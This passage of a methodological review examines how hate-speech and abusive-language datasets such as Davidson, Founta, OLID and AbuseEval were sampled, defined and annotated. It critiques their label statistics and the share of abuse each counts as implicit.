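| Civil Comments, Trump only | 13.6% | 39.4% |

The topic searches didn't bring in more implicit abuse. The explicit share hardly changed in the Wikipedia comments and rose by more than seven points in Civil Comments. It differed much more between the two corpora, by 26 to 32 points.

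The classifier scores also differed more between corpora (13 to 16 points) than between sampling methods (3 to 7 points). Averaging Razo and Kübler's F1 scores for the two classes gives a macro F1 of 81.4 for random samples of Wikipedia comments and 74.8 for topic samples. For Civil Comments the scores are 64.9 and 62.2. Razo and Kübler write that the sampling difference was about 1%, but this is roughly true only for the non-abusive comments. For abusive comments in the Wikipedia corpus, F1 fell from 65.6 with random samples to 52.0 with topic samples.

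The six datasets don't all consist of tweets, which is a good reason not to explain their whole ranking by sampling. This matters less when comparing the Founta dataset with Waseem and Hovy's, since both consist of tweets, and Wiegand and colleagues chose that pair for their word lists for this reason. Razo and Kübler's topic list was broad, so their samples don't reproduce a dataset where one argument about football and three accounts supply much of the abuse. They also didn't test a search for slurs, so their results don't show what happens in a dataset like Davidson's.

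Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung (2020), in *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets*, tried to measure selection bias without using the labels. They ran a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together, on eleven datasets in seven languages. They then compared each topic's words with keywords that researchers use to find hate speech. Their measure B1 is the average similarity between all topic words and all keywords. B2 is the average of the highest similarity in each topic. A high score means that the dataset's topics are close to the keywords.

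The Founta dataset and Waseem and Hovy's had almost the same B1 scores. With keywords about origin, for example, they scored 0.94 and 0.95. Ousidhoum and colleagues concluded that English datasets are very similar despite their different collection methods. This is hard to reconcile with Wiegand and colleagues' lists of the ten words most related to abuse in each dataset, since the lists for these two have no word in common. The reason may be that B1 ignores the labels. It can reflect how much people in a dataset talk about women, but not the fact that "football" appears almost only in the abusive tweets. B1 may also not be very sensitive, since replacing the general keywords with a dataset's own search terms changed the scores by at most 0.03.

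### Relative coverage

All this concerns the abuse that made it into the datasets. Rahman and colleagues tried to measure how far a dataset reaches beyond the abuse that a word list can find. They call their measure relative coverage:

relative coverage = 100 × (N − Nₕ) / Nₕ

N is the number of hateful posts in the dataset, and Nₕ is the number of those that contain a known hate word. The known words come from the Hatebase and No Swearing lists that Founta and colleagues used to boost their sample.

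| Dataset | Relative coverage | Share of hateful posts without a listed word |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0% | 0% |
| Founta | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| Rahman and colleagues' sample | 14.6% | 12.7% |

Rahman and colleagues describe relative coverage as the percentage of hateful posts without a known hate word, but their formula divides by the number of hateful posts that contain one. The last column of the table shows their figures converted to that percentage.

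The 0% for the Davidson dataset follows from its collection method. Davidson and colleagues kept only tweets containing a Hatebase term, and the measure's word list includes the Hatebase terms. Every hateful tweet in the dataset therefore contains a listed word, so N equals Nₕ and the numerator is zero. The result would be the same however many tweets they had labelled.

Rahman and colleagues also give 0% for Waseem and Hovy's dataset, but this figure is less convincing. Most of the dataset's search terms were not slurs, and Wiegand and colleagues found an abusive word in only 44.4% of its abusive tweets. The 0% seems to be based on the dataset having come from a keyword search. Counting with the same list would probably give a much higher figure.

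The result for the Founta dataset also depends heavily on the word list. Relative coverage of 10.4% means that about 430 of the roughly 4,560 hateful tweets in the released file contain no listed word. Yin and Zubiaga, who also took their words from Hatebase and No Swearing, found a listed word in only 54% of the hateful tweets, which would leave about 2,100 without one and put relative coverage at 85%. Rahman and colleagues' list must match far more tweets. In the test portion of their own dataset, it matched 518 of the 812 tweets that annotators labelled not hateful, though this may be partly because their classifiers were more likely to select tweets with such words. The 10.4% and 14.6% figures can still be compared because they come from the same list, but neither is a good estimate of how much hate speech a word list misses on Twitter.

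Annotators may also miss some hate that contains no slurs. In Rahman and colleagues' study, all three annotators labelled 3.36% of tweets with a listed word "hateful", but only 0.19% of tweets without one.

### Sampling without a word list

Keyword sampling is still the most common method. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive language and found that 73 used it. They also found that 26 datasets drew on pages that attract hate, 25 drew on users known to post it, and seven used a threshold on a classifier's score. Many datasets combined several methods.

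Instead of a word list, Rahman and colleagues used the classifier filter described in the previous section. This is an example of pooling, a technique from search engine research. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of the five older datasets and ran the resulting 25 models over 13.6 million English tweets. They then drew at random from all tweets above the threshold, because labelling only the highest-scoring ones had given them less varied hate speech. A lower threshold lets in more unusual tweets, but also more harmless ones.

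Active learning does not require older datasets. Researchers label a few seed posts, train a classifier on them, use it to select the next posts to label, and retrain it with the new labels. They can select the posts that the classifier rates most likely to be hateful, or the ones with the least certain predictions. Rahman and colleagues simulated both methods on the 4,725 tweets they had already labelled, starting with five hateful tweets and five others. With half of the tweets labelled, active learning had found about 80% of the hateful ones. About 23% of the tweets labelled by then were hateful, compared with 14% of the whole set. But the simulation could only select from tweets that pooling had already selected, so it provides little evidence about hate that pooling misses. Always selecting the posts rated most likely to be hateful may also keep producing posts with the same vocabulary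 as the seeds.

Another approach is to keep the keyword sample but draw other samples alongside it. *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) does this for comments about gender on YouTube channels from India, Kenya and Nigeria. For each country, the researchers drew 1,500 comments with a keyword, 1,500 completely at random, and 200 that contained no keyword. They took at most 20 comments per keyword so that a common word could not dominate the sample, as "bird" or "charlie" could in the Davidson dataset. In the keyword samples, 66% of the comments were about gender, compared with 24% to 35% in the random ones. The researchers estimate how common such comments are from the random samples alone, and use the keyword-free samples to test a classifier on comments that share no words with the search list.

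This works well for gender because about three in ten comments mention it, so a random sample of 1,500 contains around 450 that do. Hate speech makes up 0.4% of English tweets, so the same sample would contain about six hateful tweets, and the 200 keyword-free comments would probably contain none.

Researchers can use a classifier to sample rare content across the whole range from harmless to hateful. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) did this for Persian tweets in *ParsHate*. For each year from 2013 to 2022, they took 500 random tweets and 500 chosen by classifier score, with 50 from each tenth of the scale from 0 to 1. The sample therefore always included low-scoring tweets, which could contain hate that the classifier had missed. Annotators labelled 31% of the 10,000 tweets hateful, under a definition that includes attacks on political groups.

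That 31% isn't a base rate, because tweets with high scores are rare on Twitter and the method gives them as many places as tweets with low scores. But one can recover an estimate of the base rate from such a sample by weighting each score band by its real size:

base rate = s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ + … + s₁₀ × r₁₀

The base rate can be estimated by multiplying each band's share of all tweets collected by the hateful share of its labelled tweets, then adding the results. For example, if 95% of all tweets are in the lowest of ten bands, where 1% are hateful, and 60% of the tweets in each of the other bands are hateful, the base rate is about 4%. In a sample with equal numbers from each band, 54% would be hateful. The calculation isn't possible for the Davidson dataset, because it has no labelled tweets without a word from the Hatebase lexicon.

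## The definitions and labels given to crowd workers

### Three answers for each Davidson tweet

Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that its author intends to be derogatory or to humiliate or insult the group's members. The definition includes threats and calls for violence, but they didn't limit it to these because doing so would exclude a lot of hate speech. They also didn't list the kinds of group that count, such as ethnic or religious ones.

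Workers labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The team gave them its definition of hate speech and a paragraph explaining it, and asked them to consider the context as well as the words. It also told them that a word, however offensive, didn't necessarily make a tweet hate speech.

The 2017 Davidson paper doesn't define "offensive". Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, adapted the Davidson instructions when they had new annotators label 3,000 of the tweets, and their version suggests what the word might have meant to the original workers. They defined offensive language as language that is highly offensive to certain people or groups but doesn't meet the requirements for hate speech.

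One of Kern and colleagues' training examples is a tweet asking why nobody boycotts an American football team whose name was a slur for Native Americans. They explain that the tweet makes an anti-racist point and so isn't hate speech, but they still count it as offensive. An offensive word alone can therefore make a tweet offensive without making it hate speech.

If the original workers reasoned the same way, that would help explain why most tweets ended up in the middle category. Every tweet in the sample contained a word from the Hatebase list. Workers could choose "neither" if the word was harmless in context, as "bird" usually is, "hate speech" if they saw hatred of a group, and "offensive" for everything else.

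Crowd workers labelled 5% of the tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset as hate speech, compared with 11.6% in an earlier Twitter study. Davidson and colleagues suggest that their stricter criteria explain the difference, but the two studies also used different tweets, so the criteria may be only part of the explanation.

The workers didn't always follow the instruction about words. Some labelled as hate speech a tweet saying that curiosity is a b\*tch, perhaps because they took Curiosity for a person. The football tweet also ended up in the hate class. Davidson and colleagues suspect that workers skimmed such tweets and reacted to single words. Workers also missed a tweet that called a group "subhuman trash" but contained no slur. The team found these cases by reading tweets that their classifier and the workers had labelled differently, so we can't tell from them how common such mistakes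 are.

Workers could give each tweet only one label, even though a tweet can express hatred of an ethnic group and also contain a crude insult unrelated to ethnicity. Kern and colleagues thought this was too restrictive and let their own annotators give a tweet both labels.

### Slurs against women

Davidson and colleagues read the tweets their classifier had sorted and noticed that workers seemed to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hate speech but sexist ones as merely offensive. Many tweets in the offensive class contain words such as b\*tch and h\*e. The team concluded that people's biases had entered the labels and that future work should try to correct those biases.

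Davidson et al. don't report how many sexist tweets each class contains, so the strength of the pattern is unclear. The pattern also seems to depend on the word, not only on the group. The homophobic slur f\*g appears in both hate speech and offensive tweets, while the longer form f\*ggot appears mostly in hate speech. Workers may have judged tweets by how harsh a word sounds as much as by whom it attacks.

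The instructions could also be part of why workers labeled sexist tweets offensive rather than hateful. The team warned workers not to treat a word alone as hate speech, and its own examples of offensive but not hateful language include women being called names in rap lyrics. Many of the sexist tweets quote lyrics, so a careful worker might have labeled them offensive. But this doesn't explain why the same worker would be quicker to see hatred in a racist slur, and the definition names no groups, so it gives no reason to treat women differently.

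Annotators of Waseem and Hovy's dataset also found sexism hard to judge. *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019), a survey of detection methods, reports that 85% of the disagreements in that dataset concerned the label "sexism". About 20% of the tweets are sexist and 12% racist, so one would expect roughly 63% of the disagreements to concern sexism if both were equally hard to judge. The survey's explanation is that sexism is usually implicit and aimed at a whole group.

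How workers judged sexism affects what the Davidson hate class contains. *ETHOS* (2020), which introduced another hate speech dataset, criticizes the class for its lack of variety and notes that most of its tweets concern ethnicity. Because the class is so small, a modest change in how workers judged sexism would have altered it a lot. Suppose that one in twenty of the 19,190 offensive tweets expresses contempt for women as a group. Moving these 960 tweets to the hate class would enlarge it by two thirds, to about 2,390.

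Reducing the three labels to two makes the problem worse. *HateCheck* merged "offensive" and "neither" into a "non-hateful" class of 23,353 tweets. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat misogynistic tweets that workers called offensive as non-hateful. Tonneau and colleagues kept three similar classes for *HateDay*, but they gave gender as an example of a characteristic hate speech can be based on, and they had annotators follow detailed guidelines.

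### Seven definitions for the Founta tweets

Founta and colleagues wanted to find out which labels crowd workers could tell apart. They began with seven: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. They wrote a definition of each, drawing on earlier research and two dictionaries, and workers had to confirm that they had read the definitions before starting.

Founta's definition of hate speech was close to Davidson's, but it covered attacks on individuals as well as groups and required that the attack be based on attributes such as race, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, disability or gender. "Aggressive" meant angry and often violent interaction intended to harm or upset someone, and "cyberbullying" meant using force, threats or coercion to intimidate or dominate others, typically more than once.

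The definitions of "offensive" and "abusive" are much harder to tell apart:

| | Offensive language | Abusive language |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Profanity, or strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language, with "fighting or hurtful words" | Strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language that uses profanity |
| Purpose or effect | To insult | Can debase someone or something, or show intense emotion |
| Target | A particular person or group | None required |

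A typical insult with a swear word in it meets the Founta definitions of both abusive and offensive language, but swearing that insults nobody can be abusive without being offensive. Ruitenbeek, Zwart and colleagues (2022), in *Zo Grof !*, a dataset of Dutch tweets, give the example of a person swearing about a mosquito as big as their thumb. This tweet is abusive because the profanity shows strong emotion, but it isn't offensive because it has no human target.

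Ruitenbeek and colleagues do the reverse, classifying it as offensive because of the profanity and not abusive because it has no human target. The AbuseEval team also reserves "abusive" for language with a target. The Founta workers therefore had to separate two labels with overlapping definitions, and the one difference between those definitions was the reverse of how some other researchers distinguish the words.

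### From seven labels to four

In the first round, five workers labeled each of 300 tweets as normal, spam or inappropriate. If they chose inappropriate, they also picked one or more of the five kinds of abuse or suggested another. They used "offensive" and "abusive" most often, "hateful" and "aggressive" less often, and "cyberbullying" rarely. They mostly agreed, but mainly because so many tweets were clearly normal or spam.

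For the second round, the team kept the same labels and instructions and collected at least 10 votes, usually about 20, on each of the 88 tweets it had kept from the first. Agreement largely disappeared without the easy tweets. Workers had agreed that the remaining tweets were inappropriate but couldn't agree on the type of inappropriate content.

To see which labels workers mixed up, Founta and colleagues made a list of votes for each label, with one entry per tweet, and compared the lists in pairs. One of their measures was cosine similarity. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the votes for two labels on tweet i, it is

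cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The Pearson correlation uses the same formula after subtracting each label's average number of votes. It is positive if tweets with unusually many votes for one label also tend to have unusually many for the other. The Spearman correlation does the same with the tweets' ranks instead of the votes. These are the main results of the second round:

| Pair of labels | Pearson | Spearman | Cosine |
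|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive and abusive | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Offensive and aggressive | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Abusive and aggressive | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Abusive and hateful | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Offensive and hateful | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0.54 |
| Abusive and cyberbullying | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The Founta team dropped "cyberbullying" because workers rarely used it, and because bullying is by definition repeated, which a single tweet can't show. They merged "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" because these often occurred together and were correlated by at least some of the measures. They kept "hateful" because it had no significant correlation with any other label and its definition names the protected groups.

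In a third round, workers labelled the original 300 tweets again with only four labels. The team tried "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" as the name of the merged label, got similar results with each, and kept "abusive". At least four of the five workers now agreed on almost 70% of the tweets. The team used the same four labels for all 80,000 tweets.

### How strong the case for merging is

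The cosine similarity of 0.74 is not strong evidence that workers treated "offensive" and "abusive" as the same, because cosine similarity is high for any two popular labels. If two labels each got either 8 or 12 votes on every tweet, independently of each other, their cosine would be about 0.96 and their Pearson correlation would be zero. The Pearson correlation of 0.32 is more informative. Votes for one label account for about 10% of the variation in votes for the other, which is a real but fairly weak connection for two supposedly interchangeable words.

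Even this figure could be too high if the team compared raw vote counts instead of shares. Some of the 88 tweets had 10 votes and others about 20, and tweets with 20 tend to have more votes for every label, which would somewhat inflate the correlations between all pairs of labels.

The case for including "aggressive" in the merged label is even weaker. Its Pearson correlation with "abusive" was 0.01 in the second round, so the merger depends on the rank correlation and the first round's Pearson correlation of 0.20. By cosine similarity, "hateful" was much closer to "abusive" than "aggressive" was, so that measure alone would have supported merging "hateful" first.

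The definitions support keeping "hateful" separate better than the votes do. With 88 tweets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.50 for the 0.32 correlation between "abusive" and "offensive", and from about −0.09 to 0.33 for the 0.13 correlation between "abusive" and "hateful". These intervals overlap a lot, so the data don't clearly show that "hateful" was more distinct from "abusive" than "offensive" was. But "hateful" was the only remaining label with a list of attributes that workers could check, and it's the category that laws and platform rules focus on most.

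The practical argument for merging the labels is that agreement rose. A label that workers can't apply consistently is of little use for training a classifier, and every extra label costs money. But merging labels raises agreement whatever the labels mean. If two workers choose "offensive", two choose "abusive" and one chooses "aggressive", the tweet has no majority label, but after merging, the five votes are unanimous. Founta and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is closely connected to the simpler task.

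The three names tried for the merged label gave similar results. This shows that the name matters little when there is one catch-all category, but it doesn't show that the words mean the same thing. A worker who sees an insult that isn't hate speech, spam or normal has only one option left and will choose it whether it's called "offensive" or "aggressive".

Caselli and colleagues, who made AbuseEval, objected that merging abusive and offensive language under one label leaves different phenomena "collapsed and confounded". In their view, abuse depends on the speaker's intention to hurt someone, while offensiveness depends more on profanity and on how the audience feels. A tweet can then be offensive without being abusive, and a dataset that merges the two can't be used to study the difference.

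The votes can't refute this objection, because they show only that crowd workers didn't separate the labels when given these definitions, not that the phenomena are the same. The confusion could come from the definitions or from workers reading them quickly. A better test would give annotators clearly different definitions and check whether they could apply them.

Ruitenbeek and colleagues labelled 11,292 Dutch tweets separately for offensiveness and abuse, and required a target only for abuse. They found 3,783 offensive tweets and 2,097 abusive ones, so roughly 1,700 were offensive but not abusive. Only 263 of the offensive tweets had no target, so most of the difference must come from other parts of the definitions, such as whether the language debases, harasses or threatens the target.

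But the annotators were also the paper's authors, and even they often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa for whether a tweet was offensive was 0.47, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The best classifier reached a macro F1 of only 0.637 at telling the two categories apart. People who know the definitions well can draw the distinction, but this study didn't test whether crowd workers could. Yin and Zubiaga think crowd workers often confuse the two while experts can keep them apart.

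The merger probably does little harm if someone only wants to filter out foul language, but it does more if they want to find abuse in the stricter sense. The "abusive" label doesn't separate vicious insults from swearing about the weather.

*Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (2022) renamed Founta's merged "abusive" label as "offensive" so that the Founta and Davidson datasets would have the same labels. The two labels roughly match, since both mostly cover foul language that workers didn't consider hateful. But hate speech makes up about 7% of the objectionable tweets in the Davidson file and 16% in the Founta file. Differences in the tweets and definitions, which remain after the renaming, could both contribute to this gap.

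### Definitions since 2018

Researchers still haven't agreed on a definition of hate speech. In a 2025 survey of 135 datasets, Wang and colleagues found no definition for 23 (17%). Another 71 (53%) used an earlier definition and 41 (30%) had their own. Of the definitions they found, 60% give a basis for hate, such as race or religion, 47% divide it into types, and 36% refer to intent. Founta's definition gives a basis and refers to intent, while Davidson's refers to intent but gives no basis.

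In only four of the surveyed datasets could annotators choose several labels from a flat list. In another 24, they chose one of several exclusive categories, as Davidson's and Founta's annotators did. A further 54 use a hierarchy of questions, usually starting with whether the post is hateful or abusive. Wang and colleagues warn that exclusive categories assume clear boundaries, which the posts often don't have.

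They argue that looking for one complete definition is a mistake. They treat a definition of hate speech as what the sociologist Max Weber called an ideal type, a simplified model that emphasises what an observer considers important and leaves out the rest. They say researchers should therefore explain what their definition emphasises and why. One of their examples is casual misogyny, which is so embedded in some communities that annotators may have to examine their own habits to recognise it. This could partly explain how annotators labelled the sexist tweets in the Davidson dataset.

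Other researchers, such as Poletto and colleagues in their 2021 survey, want shared frameworks and benchmarks. Their case is strongest for people who want to combine datasets or compare classifiers, because a result under one definition may not hold under another. Documentation would help them decide which datasets to combine, but it wouldn't make the labels compatible.

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions, including Davidson's and Founta's, and broke them into 14 elements. Their minimal definition has four: a form of communication, a target, harmful content, and the attributes for which the author attacks the target. Without the attributes, it becomes a definition of offensive language. They advise against defining hate speech by "protected groups", because which groups are protected depends on the country and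 its laws.

Melis and colleagues then gave three small language models different definitions and asked them to classify posts. The definitions changed the results, but not in a consistent direction. On *HateCheck*, Flan-T5's macro F1 rose from 72.2 without a definition to 76.3 with one of theirs, while Llama 3's fell from 84.8 to 80.1 at best. They suspect that Llama 3 had been trained on the test. The models are weak by current standards, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to newer ones.

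*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) suggests that definitions of hate speech differ less than this debate implies. GPT-5.4 applied six definitions to 392 conversations, and its labels for hate speech differed in only 3 to 20 cases per 1,000, compared with 209 to 587 for non-violent crime. But the conversations came from HarmBench, a test of harmful requests that has no hate speech category. If hardly any are near the boundary of hate speech, even quite different definitions will give the same labels.

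For *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators relabelled existing datasets of hateful and offensive language in three languages under a new definition. The researchers concluded that the original English and French labels seemed to follow a narrower definition than theirs, and that the Greek labels were broader because that dataset was about offensive language. The new annotators also disagreed with one another, giving 29% of the English texts at least one "yes" and one "no". *xList-Hate* (2026), which proposes a checklist for detecting hate speech, also attributes differences between datasets partly to legal, institutional and scholarly definitions that still differ.

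Guidelines also differ on how to treat offensive words. Those for *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) describe slurs and highly uncivil language as "often indicative of hate", and usually count demeaning insults against individuals as hateful. Davidson's workers were told to be wary of inferring hate from a word. An insult they labelled offensive in 2017 could easily be hate speech under the 2026 guidelines, even if everyone understood the tweet and the instructions correctly.

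## AbuseEval: separating explicit, implicit and no abuse

### OLID's definition of offensive

Davidson's and Founta's workers chose one label per tweet, but OLID's crowd workers answered up to three questions about each. Zampieri and colleagues call these questions levels A, B and C.

At level A, workers decided whether a tweet was offensive, meaning that it contained "any form of non-acceptable language (profanity) or a targeted offense", which could be veiled. At level B, they separated targeted insults and threats from untargeted swearing. At level C, they recorded whether the target was an individual, a group, or something else, such as an organisation, an event or an issue.

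| OLID label | Tweets | Share of 14,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Not offensive | 9,460 | 67.1% |
| Offensive, untargeted | 551 | 3.9% |
| Offensive, aimed at an individual | 2,507 | 17.8% |
| Offensive, aimed at a group | 1,152 | 8.2% |
| Offensive, aimed at something else | 430 | 3.0% |

The offensive class therefore includes both a tweet about the "WORST EXPERIENCE OF MY F\*CKING LIFE" and insults that contain no swear words. The number of tweets aimed at groups doesn't measure hate speech, because the groups include supporters of a political party and half of OLID came from political searches.

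The workers didn't always follow the definition, under which any profanity should have been enough to make a tweet offensive. *Do You Really Want to Hurt Me?* (Pamungkas, Basile and Patti, 2020) picked out the 1,320 training tweets that contain a word from the No Swearing list. Workers had labelled 209 of them not offensive. One of these thanks a friend for brightening up a "sh\*tty day", so the workers may have been using common sense. There seem to be errors in the other direction too. *Duluth at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), by a team that entered the OLID competition and its successor, reports "quite a few false positives" among the official labels, meaning tweets that workers labelled offensive although they weren't.

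### Marking tweets by their profanity

Caselli and colleagues annotated OLID in two separate exercises, which are easy to confuse because both used the labels "explicit" and "implicit". Only the later one produced AbuseEval.

The earlier one began with a suspicion that OLID's labels mostly depended on whether a tweet contained offensive words. Caselli and colleagues had built a detector that flagged any tweet containing one of 861 such words. Its macro F1 was 0.722, against 0.828 for the competition's best system. To see how much of the offence was visible in the words, they labelled OLID's offensive tweets explicit if they contained a profanity or a slur, and implicit otherwise.

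None of the annotators was a native English speaker, so they looked up unfamiliar expressions in Urban Dictionary, a user-written slang dictionary. If any listed meaning of an abbreviation was offensive, they labeled the whole tweet explicit. Because the label depends only on vocabulary, a tweet calling a woman "hot af" is explicit even though it's meant as a compliment.

The training set had 2,901 explicitly abusive tweets and 1,499 implicitly abusive ones, a split of 66% to 34%. The test set had 154 explicit and 86 implicit tweets, so 64% were explicit. The paper gives 59% for the test set, which can't be right because it conflicts with these counts and with another of the paper's figures.

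Caselli and colleagues calculate that a perfect dictionary, containing every profanity and slur in every spelling, would reach an F1 of 0.783 on the offensive test tweets. They assume that it would flag all the explicit tweets and nothing else, so its precision would be 1 and its recall would equal the explicit share. A recall of 0.642 gives an F1 of 2 × 0.642 / 1.642, or 0.782, which matches their figure apart from rounding. A recall of 0.59 gives only 0.742, which is below the winning system's 0.751, whereas the paper puts the dictionary three points above it. The 59% may come from the later exercise, in which 106 of the 178 abusive test tweets (59.6%) are explicit.

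A real dictionary would score below 0.783, because it would also flag profane tweets that OLID labels not offensive.

The 66% also depends on counting profanity very broadly. Pamungkas and colleagues found a word from the No Swearing list in 1,111 of the 4,400 offensive training tweets, or 25%. Caselli and colleagues must have counted many insults and slang terms that aren't on that list.

### The AbuseEval scheme

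Counting profanities did not show whether the tweets were abusive. For AbuseEval, Caselli and colleagues defined abusive language as hurtful language that a speaker uses to insult or offend others over their personal qualities, appearance, social status, opinions, statements or actions. This is much broader than Founta's definition of hate speech, which must concern an attribute such as race or religion. It is narrower than OLID's "offensive" in one respect, because it excludes swearing without a human target.

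They wrote the guidelines as a decision tree, to leave annotators less room for personal interpretation. The checks are roughly these:

1. Is the tweet an utterance, meaning a grammatical and intelligible piece of language with a meaning and an intention? Strings of hashtags and unfinished sentences fail this check. "@USER you f\*cking -" fails because the missing word could be "genius" or "idiot". Annotators label such a tweet not abusive, unless it has an abusive hashtag, which makes it explicit.
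2. Is the abuse only inside a quotation? If so, and if nothing suggests that the author agrees with it, the tweet is not abusive.
3. Does the author aim at another person or group? Profanity on its own doesn't qualify, and neither do insults that authors direct at themselves.
4. Is there surface evidence of abuse? This can be a profanity used to debase the target, but also an imperative ("Go to hell!"), a phrase that performs the hostility ("I HATE HER SO MUCH"), an idiom, or a clearly negative noun or adjective. A tweet with such evidence is explicit. If readers have to infer the abuse, for example from sarcasm or a rhetorical question, it is implicit.
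5. Can annotators interpret the tweet without knowing the conversation around it? If they can't, they label it not abusive.

The examples of implicit abuse include a tweet that begins "Wonder how many children he molested" and one telling someone in England that their "views on gun control stopped mattering in 1776". The second is hardly vicious, but it belittles someone for an opinion.

The fourth check is hard to apply. Caselli and colleagues give the label "implicit" to a tweet claiming that "4 out of 10 British people are basically full-on racists" and adding that four in ten voters choose the Conservatives. "Racists" is a clearly negative noun, so the abuse of British people is explicit. The only thing readers have to infer is that the tweet is aimed at Conservative voters. The label therefore depends on whether the annotator takes the target to be British people or Conservative voters.

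The fifth check matters most. "I miss you b\*tch!!" and "N\*gga we're going next week" both count as not abusive in AbuseEval, because each could be a threat or an ordinary message between friends. Caselli and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising the slang or dialect of particular communities. Annotators were allowed to look up the conversation, but this can rarely have been possible. According to *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, OLID's makers stored no tweet IDs or user data and replaced the names of mentioned accounts with a placeholder.

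This caution probably removes more implicit than explicit abuse, since a veiled insult is more likely to depend on the preceding messages. It also means that "not abusive" covers both harmless tweets and tweets the annotator couldn't interpret, and the published labels don't distinguish the two.

### The label distribution

| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit abuse | 2,023 (15.3%) | 106 (12.3%) |
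| Implicit abuse | 726 (5.5%) | 72 (8.4%) |
| Not abusive, though offensive in OLID | 1,651 (12.5%) | 62 (7.2%) |
| Not abusive, because not offensive in OLID | 8,840 (66.8%) | 620 (72.1%) |
| Total | 13,240 | 860 |

Combining the last two kinds of tweet gives 10,491 not abusive training tweets (79.2%) and 682 not abusive test tweets (79.3%).

AbuseEval labels 1,651 (37.5%) of the 4,400 training tweets that OLID labels offensive as not abusive. OLID's workers had marked 1,321 of these as targeted insults or threats, so they didn't see most of them as the harmless swearing that Caselli and colleagues emphasise when they criticise OLID's definition. Targets that aren't people can explain at most 395 of the 1,321, because OLID has only 395 such training tweets. So in at least 926 cases, OLID's workers saw an insult or threat to a person or group, and the AbuseEval annotator either disagreed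 or couldn't tell. Some of these are probably the false positives that the Duluth team noticed. Others may be harsh political criticism, which is easy to read as an insult.

The opposite conflict also occurs. AbuseEval defines abuse as always having a target, but OLID's workers had marked 194 of the 2,749 abusive training tweets, about 7%, as untargeted.

Swearing explains part of the drop. Pamungkas and colleagues judged whether each swear word in their 1,320 tweets contributed to an insult or to other abuse. Of the 1,296 swear words in tweets that OLID labels offensive, 728, or 56%, were not abusive. Most of these were used for emphasis or to vent feelings. Two annotators agreed on 85.7% of all the words, and a third settled the rest, so this finding is fairly solid. The judgments apply to individual words, though, and a tweet with a harmless swear word can still contain an insult elsewhere.

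### What "implicit" means in practice

Caselli and colleagues published the labels from both exercises in their *AbuseEval* repository, so one can match them tweet by tweet. These are the results for the 240 offensive test tweets:

| Label under the profanity rule | Explicit abuse in AbuseEval | Implicit abuse in AbuseEval | Not abusive in AbuseEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit (154) | 103 | 0 | 51 |
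| Implicit (86) | 3 | 72 | 11 |

The two exercises gave the same explicitness label to 175 of the 178 abusive tweets. The guidelines allow for explicit abuse without profanity, but the annotator moved only three tweets for that reason. Perhaps the profanity rule was broad enough to have already caught words like "sociopath". The earlier labels may also have influenced the later ones. In practice, implicit abuse in the test set is abuse without a word that Caselli and colleagues considered profane.

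The share of abuse counted as implicit depends heavily on the choice of word list. Yin and Zubiaga count abuse as implicit if it contains no word from their list. They find a listed word in 764 of AbuseEval's 2,927 abusive tweets, so by their definition 74% of the abuse is implicit, compared with 27% by AbuseEval's own labels. For example, the tweet "He. Is. A. Sociopath." is labelled explicit in AbuseEval but presumably counts as implicit for Yin and Zubiaga.

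The share of abuse that is implicit also differs more than it should between the training set (26%) and the test set (40%). The gap arose during the AbuseEval annotation. In the test set, 72 of the 86 offensive tweets without profanity (84%) became implicit abuse, compared with at most 726 of 1,499 (48%) in the training set. The tweets themselves don't seem to be the reason, since the profanity rule labelled similar shares of the offensive tweets as implicit, 34% in the training set and 36% in the test set.

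Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference this large. The test tweets may have been nastier in a way the profanity count doesn't capture, or the annotator may have applied a different standard to them. If 84% of the training tweets without profanity had also been labeled implicit abuse, the training set would contain about 1,255 implicit tweets instead of 726. A classifier trained on one set and tested on the other may therefore score lower because of the labels.

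### Abuse among the tweets that nobody reread

Because Caselli and colleagues reread only OLID's offensive tweets, any abuse that the crowd workers had missed is still in AbuseEval's "not abusive" class.

AbuseEval seems to miss few abusive tweets that contain swear words. Pamungkas and colleagues also judged the 215 swear words in the 209 supposedly inoffensive training tweets and found 52 of the words abusive, including "bullsh\*t" in a reply to someone's remark about liberals. AbuseEval therefore missed at most 52 such tweets, compared with the 2,023 it labels explicit.

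Nobody can use a word list to look for missed implicit abuse. OLID's definition did include veiled offences, so its workers should have caught some. But veiled insults are easy to overlook, especially for someone paid to get through many tweets quickly. Because the pool of unread tweets is so large, even a low rate of missed abuse would matter:

| Share of the 9,460 unread tweets that are implicit abuse | Implicit tweets in total | Implicit share of all abuse |
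|---|---|---|
| 0% (as published) | 798 | 27% |
| 1% | 893 | 30% |
| 5% | 1,271 | 37% |
| 10% | 1,744 | 45% |

The rates are hypothetical. Rereading a random 500 of these tweets would have given a rough estimate of the real rate. Until someone does this, it's best to treat the implicit shares, 27% of OLID's abusive tweets and 5.7% of all its tweets, as lower bounds. When a classifier correctly flags an abusive tweet that the annotation missed, the flag counts as a false positive.

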